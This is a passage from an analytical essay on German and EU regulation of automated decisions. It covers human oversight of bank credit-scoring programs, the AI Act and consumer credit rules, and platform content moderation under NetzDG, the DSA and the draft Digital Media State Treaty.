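Under both the GDPR and the first ruling, much depends on the employee who stands between the program and the customer, often called the human in the loop. Dreyer and Schulz had already pointed out in 2018 that data protection law alone does not determine how much influence this person has. If employees are liable for a bad decision, for instance, following the program may be safer for them. Dreyer and Schulz called for research on the whole "architecture" of a decision, and Züger and six colleagues, including Schulz,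 carried out such a study on German consumer loans of up to about one million euros.

The team began with a literature search and a rough model of who does what in lending. They held a roundtable with 13 experts from banks, credit bureaus, research and consumer groups, and conducted 13 interviews with 19 experts. Ten of the interviewees worked for lenders, and the others included debt counsellors and people from Schufa and the financial regulator BaFin. The researchers coded the interview transcripts, which produced 694 codes, and revised their model after each round.

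According to the interviewees, the bank's program combines its own data, such as income and account history, with the external credit score and shows the front-desk advisor a coloured light. Green means the advisor should generally approve the loan, and red means a refusal. Yellow means the program has no clear recommendation, and the advisor passes the application to a risk analyst, who looks at additional criteria and can decide largely independently. The woman on parental leave would be better off with a yellow light than a red one, because yellow guarantees that a second person examines her case.

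Management sets the rules that determine the lights. Managers said the programs followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning, but some employees who used them every day called them AI. An employee who overestimates the program in this way may hesitate to contradict its result. The researchers did not inspect the software, so their description relies on what the banks' staff told them.

Employees also described cases in which they bypassed the program. One bank made a home loan to parents on parental leave after an employee suggested doing everything manually. In another case, a man had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The money easily covered the gap, but the program treated him as having no income. Online forms make such problems worse because they may have no free text field where customers can explain their situation.

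The study classifies what the employees do using a list of nine roles by the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price. In the "corrective" role, a person fixes the system's errors or biases or adjusts its output to a situation. In the "resilience" role, a person takes over when the system breaks down. Züger and colleagues widened the resilience role to include the yellow light, where the program works as intended but hands uncertain decisions to a person. They also added a "special case handling" role for employees who recognise that a case does not fit the program and take it out of the automated process.

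The new role overlaps with the corrective one, but the distinction is useful for lawmakers. With a yellow light, the program flags the case as uncertain. A program that counts the severance case as zero income may calculate high confidence and show red, so somebody else has to notice the problem. A rule that only requires programs to refer doubtful cases to a person would miss the applicants who need one most.

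The authors also defined the human in the loop very broadly, as anyone who significantly affects the quality of decisions at any stage of the system's life. This can include the managers who write the rules and even applicants, who increasingly enter their own data without help. This definition is sensible for finding out where mistakes come from, but it does not fit the right to human review, since a manager who set an income threshold two years ago has not heard the woman's case.

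### What human discretion is worth

Whether employees use their freedom depends partly on the bank. Züger and colleagues grouped the influences on them into factors that concern the employees, factors that concern the technology, and external conditions such as the law and a shortage of skilled staff. An employee whose bonus depends on loan volume, for example, will probably take more risks than one whose bonus depends on accurate forecasts. Someone who fears serious consequences for a single mistake may be less willing to depart from the program's recommendation. On the technical side, much depends on whether the form can capture unusual circumstances and whether the bank records and corrects the program's errors.

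The study makes four recommendations. Banks should make the whole decision process clear to their employees, possibly by appointing someone to oversee it. They should also make it clear to customers. Programs should be able to refer uncertain cases to a person, and employees should be allowed to make exceptions for cases that the program cannot handle. The last two recommendations are based on practices the researchers found in the banks and considered worth copying.

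The same freedom can also hurt applicants. In the study, an advisor for business customers described colleagues who rejected a sound application because the bank had once had a default in that sector. A financial researcher reported that one lender refuses even consumer loans if an employee has a bad gut feeling, although everything looks good on paper. The woman on parental leave could meet an advisor who understands her situation or one who doubts that young mothers go back to work. Such a prejudice may be harder to find than a bad rule in a program, because testers cannot send a loan officer thousands of invented applications.

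The interviews do not show how often either thing happens. The study covers one country and relies on what people said about their own field, and bank employees have an obvious reason to stress the value of their judgement. Hofmann had written in 2022 that people who work with automated decisions follow them in almost 100 per cent of cases, which is hard to reconcile with the banks' confident accounts. Records of how often employees overruled a red or green light would help to settle this, but the study has none. It also did not measure whether employees made better decisions than the program would have made alone. The researchers left that comparison to future work, but they planned three more case studies and named content moderation and aviation as possible fields.

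### The AI Act and the new rules on consumer credit

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, and override it. Applicants can demand an explanation of the system's role in a decision that harms them, even if an employee made the final decision. Lenders must also assess in advance which groups the system is likely to affect, which comes close to the wider impact assessments that Dreyer and Schulz had suggested. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

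However, the Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people. If the interviewees described their programs correctly, many of the traffic lights are probably outside its scope, although it may cover a statistical credit score that feeds into them. The bank could then have fewer duties under the Act with a crude program than with a sophisticated one, even though the crude one is more likely to misjudge a woman on parental leave.

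The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit avoids this problem because it covers any automated processing of personal data in a credit check. National rules based on it were due to apply from 20 November 2026. For most consumer loans of up to 100,000 euros, applicants can ask for a clear explanation, state their view and have a person review the decision, whether or not it was fully automated. The woman would no longer have to prove that the bank employee had merely followed the red light.

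Also in November 2025, the Commission proposed a change that may weaken Article 22. It would clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. Banks could then more easily use the contract exception, which Dreyer and Schulz wanted to keep narrow.

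## Platform rules, algorithms and freedom of expression

A bank's program decides about one applicant at a time, while a social network's software affects both the author of a post and everyone who might have read it. Suppose a woman writes on Facebook that the mayor is a crook. If the town hall ordered Facebook to delete the post, she could challenge the order in court as a breach of her right to free expression. If Facebook itself decides to delete the post, or ranks it so low that hardly anyone sees it, the company is applying rules she accepted when she opened her account.

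Facebook also has rights. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in July 2021 that platforms may forbid speech that the law allows, and it treated making and applying such rules as constitutionally protected speech. Mast, Kettemann and Schulz (2024), in *Private ordering of media organisations and platform operators*, point out that platforms can therefore act against lawful but harmful posts that the state could not restrict directly. A ministry that cannot ban a post may then be tempted to get a company to remove it, by threatening fines or just by complaining loudly enough. The woman would lose her post because of the state but have no official order to challenge.

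### The NetzDG and its critics

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) of 2017 wrote this kind of pressure into law. It applied to social networks with at least two million registered users in Germany. They had to remove or block a reported post within 24 hours if it was "manifestly unlawful", and generally within seven days if it was less obviously unlawful. Companies that failed to set up a working complaints system risked fines of up to 50 million euros.

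The government argued that it was only enforcing existing law. The Act created no new speech offences and referred to about twenty from the criminal code, including insult, threats and incitement to hatred. The companies' voluntary promises in 2015 had achieved too little. In a test in early 2017, Facebook removed 39 per cent of the criminal posts that ordinary users reported, and Twitter removed 1 per cent. The government also stressed that a single wrong decision would not lead to a fine, because the penalties were for systematic failures.

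Schulz opposed the NetzDG from the start. HIIG lists a 2017 article by Schulz whose title translates as "Remarkable haste: the NetzDG endangers the communication freedoms". In comments on the draft that year and in the 2018 paper, Schulz objected mainly to the law's incentives. Under the Act, a company could be fined for leaving an unlawful post online but not for deleting a lawful one, so deletion was the safe choice in doubtful cases. Many cases are doubtful. Calling the mayor a crook, for example, may be a criminal insult or fair comment on a bribery trial, and a moderator with hundreds of reports to get through has little time to find out which. The original law also gave a post's author no right to have its deletion reviewed.

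Schulz also objected on the basis of EU law, under which online services are regulated mainly by the country where they are based. For most large networks that is Ireland. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a similar Austrian law on this ground.

The first figures did not show mass deletion. In the first half of 2018, Facebook removed about a fifth of the posts that users reported under the Act, YouTube about a quarter and Twitter about a tenth. A 2020 evaluation for the Justice Ministry found no solid evidence of systematic over-removal. But a removal rate does not measure how many of the deleted posts were lawful, and outsiders could not see the posts. Facebook checked reported posts against its own Community Standards first and applied German law only to those that remained. If the threat of fines made the company stricter, most of the effect would have been in removals under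 the Community Standards, which did not count as removals under the Act.

So the evidence refutes the worst predictions about the NetzDG but has little bearing on Schulz's point about incentives. In 2021 parliament accepted part of the criticism and gave authors and complainants a way to have the company reconsider its decision. Mast and colleagues note that the amended law also let authorities certify private arbitration bodies for such disputes.

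### The Council of Europe committee

While Germany was drafting the NetzDG, Schulz chaired an expert committee on internet intermediaries at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The committee worked in 2016 and 2017. Its members were government representatives and independent experts, including Kettemann. It produced a study and a draft recommendation to the member states.

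The researcher Ben Wagner was rapporteur for the study, *Algorithms and Human Rights*. It went well beyond platforms and examined how automated data processing affects fair trials, privacy, elections, social rights and expression. It raised concerns about automated filters, which can remove lawful speech without the author learning why. It recommended that authorities and companies assess the effects on human rights before they use automated systems, and that public bodies remain responsible for decisions they base on them.

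The Council's Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, adopted the recommendation in March 2018. The non-binding text covers the roles and responsibilities of internet intermediaries. One half addresses states and the other addresses companies, which should respect human rights whatever the state does, publish clear rules and offer effective complaints procedures.

Parts of the recommendation's half for states read like a comment on the NetzDG. Under the recommendation, states should normally get a decision from a court or another independent authority before they make an intermediary restrict content. They should not use means outside the law to put pressure on companies. Sanctions should be proportionate, since excessive ones are likely to make companies restrict lawful content too. Critics saw the same incentive in the NetzDG, which had taken effect a few months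 before the German government, among others, adopted the recommendation. The recommendation could not force Germany to change the law.

### How Facebook makes its rules

If platforms mostly apply their own rules, it matters who writes them. Kettemann and Schulz studied this in the 2020 pilot study *Setting Rules for 2.7 Billion*. Facebook gave them access to the staff who develop its Community Standards, which let them conduct interviews and observe the process. They focused more on how rules are made than on how moderators or software later apply them.

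They found a fairly elaborate procedure in which employees work on proposed changes, consult outside experts and interest groups, and discuss the results in internal meetings before a new rule takes effect. Mast and colleagues cite the study as evidence that rule-making on large platforms has become highly complex and follows procedural rules of its own. In the early years, by their account, Facebook's moderators simply took down whatever gave them a bad gut feeling. Now there are several levels of rules, with the company's mission at the top, then a set of "values" such as safety, privacy and dignity, and then the Community Standards that the woman's post has to meet.

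This resembles lawmaking in some respects, but users elect nobody, and Facebook chooses whom to consult. In 2009, Facebook let users vote on its terms of use, but only 668,872 people took part, less than one per cent of those registered. Consent to the terms is a weak substitute for voting, because hardly anyone reads them. Mast and colleagues suggest other standards for judging private rules, such as whether the people affected can take part and whether the rules respect fundamental rights. By the first standard, consulting interest groups is better than nothing, but it favours groups that have the staff for it.

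The study is limited, as research inside a company usually is, because the company decides what the researchers see. It was also a first look at one platform at one time. Even if the platform writes its rules carefully, the result for the woman may depend on a classifier that cannot tell an insult from an accusation.

### "Hybrid speech governance" and the DSA

In a lecture in Innsbruck in March 2023, Schulz described the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) as "hybrid speech governance", and he and Christian Ollig published an article on the idea that year. Public and private rules both determine what people can say on a platform, and they increasingly affect each other. Mast and colleagues therefore treat hybrid orders as a category of their own. The approach is close to second-order regulation, since the law lets platforms write their own rules but sets conditions for them. According to Ollig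 (2025), the DSA changes the companies' role from simply service providers to "regulators" of the spaces they run, who are expected to take responsibility for fundamental rights.

The best example is Article 14(4), which requires platforms to enforce their own terms diligently, objectively and proportionately, with due regard to users' fundamental rights. Facebook can still ban insults that German criminal law allows. But before it deletes the post about the mayor, it must consider that criticism of politicians has special weight.

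German courts had already moved in this direction. In its 2021 ruling, the Federal Court of Justice used the law on standard contract terms, which normally protects customers from unfair small print, to require Facebook to follow a fair procedure. The company may not exclude people arbitrarily, and it must hear users before it shuts them out and give reasons if they ask. Some lawyers compare these obligations to those of a public authority.

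The DSA, which has applied in full since February 2024, sets out a longer procedure. The platform must tell the woman why it removed her post or reduced its visibility. She can complain to the platform, go to an independent dispute resolution body, or do both in turn. She can also complain to the national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator, or go to the ordinary courts. Mast and colleagues compare the stages to the levels of a court system, with the channel for reporting posts as the first. The comparison fits that first stage slightly less well, because the DSA requires the channel only for illegal content, while the later stages also cover decisions under a platform's own terms.

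For ranking, the DSA relies more on disclosure and choice. Platforms must explain the main criteria of their recommendation systems, and very large platforms must offer at least one version that does not use a user profile. The DSA does not prescribe what rankings should favour.

The focus on private rules makes sense given how platforms moderate. In a submission to the Federal Constitutional Court, D64 (2026), a German association for digital policy, stated that more than 99 per cent of moderation measures on very large platforms rest on the platforms' own terms. A law that dealt only with illegal posts, as the NetzDG did, would miss nearly all of these measures. D64 also doubts that platforms take fundamental rights into account when so many of their decisions are automated. This is a serious problem for the hybrid model because proportionality requires someone to weigh the particular case,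 and a filter that handles millions of posts a day may do so badly or not at all.

Appeals can correct some of the mistakes. Virkkunen (2026), the Commission's executive vice-president, said in answer to a question in the European Parliament that platforms had already restored millions of items after users appealed. This is good evidence that the procedure works for people who use it, but it also means that platforms had wrongly removed millions of items. The figure leaves out users who did not appeal.

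When Mast and colleagues wrote, neither the EU's Court of Justice nor Germany's Constitutional Court had decided whether a platform's moderation is protected as free expression. Stronger protection would leave less room for legal requirements on platforms' own rules.

### Is the DSA indirect censorship?

Critics of the DSA see the combination of public and private rules as a way for the state to censor through companies. US Vice-President J.D. Vance warned of digital censorship in Europe at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. That July, the Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee called the DSA a foreign censorship threat in a report. A document filed with the Austrian Parliament, apparently a German translation of a follow-up report, goes further and presents the DSA as the result of decades of European efforts to silence political opposition.

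Kettemann and Schulz answered such attacks in March 2026 in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, under a headline that translates as "This is not censorship!". In July they argued in HIIG's *Between accusations of censorship and platform power* (2026) that censorship in German law means state control of media content before publication in order to suppress unwelcome political speech. They say the DSA provides for no such control and limits private power over speech by giving users rights against companies that used to delete posts without explanation. Virkkunen makes the related point that the DSA does not itself define illegal content and leaves this mainly to national law.

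Kettemann and Schulz also defend "trusted flaggers", organisations such as consumer associations whose reports platforms must prioritise. Critics regard them as an arm of the state, partly because some receive public money. Kettemann and Schulz reply that flaggers only report posts and that the platform decides what to do about them. They accept that state funding of such groups is sensitive and requires transparency.

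The definition answers the charge of censorship in the strict sense, but a state can violate freedom of expression without checking anything before publication. The more careful critics worry about pressure on companies to remove lawful posts afterwards. The two authors concede that a legal framework creates an incentive for excessive caution if it punishes platforms more severely for leaving illegal posts up than for removing legal ones. This is Schulz's old objection to the NetzDG. Yet they call over-removal evidence of the power of private platforms, and not of state censorship. If the law creates part of the incentive to over-remove, the state is partly responsible for the result.

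As a remedy, they propose that the national regulators make clear that careless over-removal can itself be a "systemic risk". Very large platforms, those with more than 45 million users in the EU, must assess and reduce such risks, which include negative effects on public debate and elections. A regulator could then object to a platform deleting too much as well as too little.

But the critics' case is strongest against the systemic risk rules. The terms are vague and the fines can reach six per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, so a platform may well decide that the cheapest way to reduce a risk to public debate is to rank lawful but controversial posts lower. Kettemann and Schulz themselves warn that companies, auditors and authorities could increasingly determine which risks in communication are acceptable, and that the line between risk management and indirect steering by the state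 needs constant scrutiny. Their own wording is not always careful about that line. They list disinformation alongside hate speech as something freedom of expression does not cover, although many false statements are legal in Germany.

Whether the rules threaten free expression depends largely on how the Commission uses its powers. The fine that Kettemann and Schulz mention, 120 million euros against X in December 2025, was for failures of transparency, so it is a poor example of censorship. A fine for leaving lawful political posts online would be a stronger one. On the evidence so far, the American report's claim of a plan to silence the opposition looks far-fetched, but the concern about vague duties and large fines is reasonable.

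### The draft Digital Media State Treaty

Germany's federal states, which are responsible for media law, now want to influence ranking more directly. Their current media treaty requires search engines and social networks to disclose their main ranking criteria and forbids them from systematically disadvantaging journalism without good reason. The draft second part of a new Digital Media State Treaty would also require platforms to promote some content.

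*Neue Regeln für große Plattformen* (2026), an article in the trade union magazine Menschen Machen Medien, describes a plan under which at least every fifth recommendation in a personal feed would have to come from a provider with "public value" status, although the German states have not settled the exact quota. Media authorities would grant the status based on spending on things like news, local information and editorial staff. Public broadcasters and the private channels RTL and Sat.1 would get it automatically. Platforms would also have to allow links to journalistic websites free of charge and could not rank posts lower for containing them.

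The states argue that the usual algorithms favour lurid or emotional content and that the media landscape is becoming shallower and more uniform. Limits on outside links also reduce publishers' readership and therefore their income. Similar arguments apply to AI services that answer questions directly. *Broadcasting Commission publishes key points for new state digital media treaty* (Meese, 2025) summarises proposals that the states adopted in October 2025, under which such services might have to name and link their sources and check the plausibility of their answers against reliable sources. The government of North Rhine-Westphalia (Landesregierung NRW) considers AI services relevant to the formation of opinion and expects source links to make journalism easier to find.

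A quota goes further than the DSA's conditions for private rules, because it determines what fills part of the feed. The woman's post about the mayor would stay up, but a local newspaper's report on the same affair could get a guaranteed place while her post would not. If she linked to her own blog, the ban on ranking posts with links lower would not help her either. The initiative Save Social therefore wants the ban to cover all links.

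One risk is that authorities will favour outlets they like. The media lawyer Jan Christopher Kalbhenn replies that the criteria are quantitative and do not exclude right-wing outlets. Another media lawyer, Jörg Frederik Ferreau, agrees that the status must not depend on political leanings but objects to giving it to whole groups of providers automatically. Users could switch the promoted content off completely, which considerably weakens the censorship objection but also means that the people who care least about news may never see it.

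Schulz, Dreyer, Jasmin Hamid Habib, Kettemann and Mast commented on the draft in a statement that the Hans-Bredow-Institut (2026) published in November 2026. According to the Hans-Bredow-Institut's *UNESCO-Fachausschuss „Kommunikation und Information“ am HBI* (2026), they welcomed many of the draft's aims but saw considerable problems in how the states want to achieve them, including in the rules for AI information systems. The public hearing on the draft closed on 13 November.

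Schulz added that anyone who wants to regulate AI information systems has to know how they work and how people use them, because rules made without this knowledge fail to achieve their purpose. For example, the proposed source links bring a newspaper readers only if people click on them, and someone who has just read a complete answer has little reason to.
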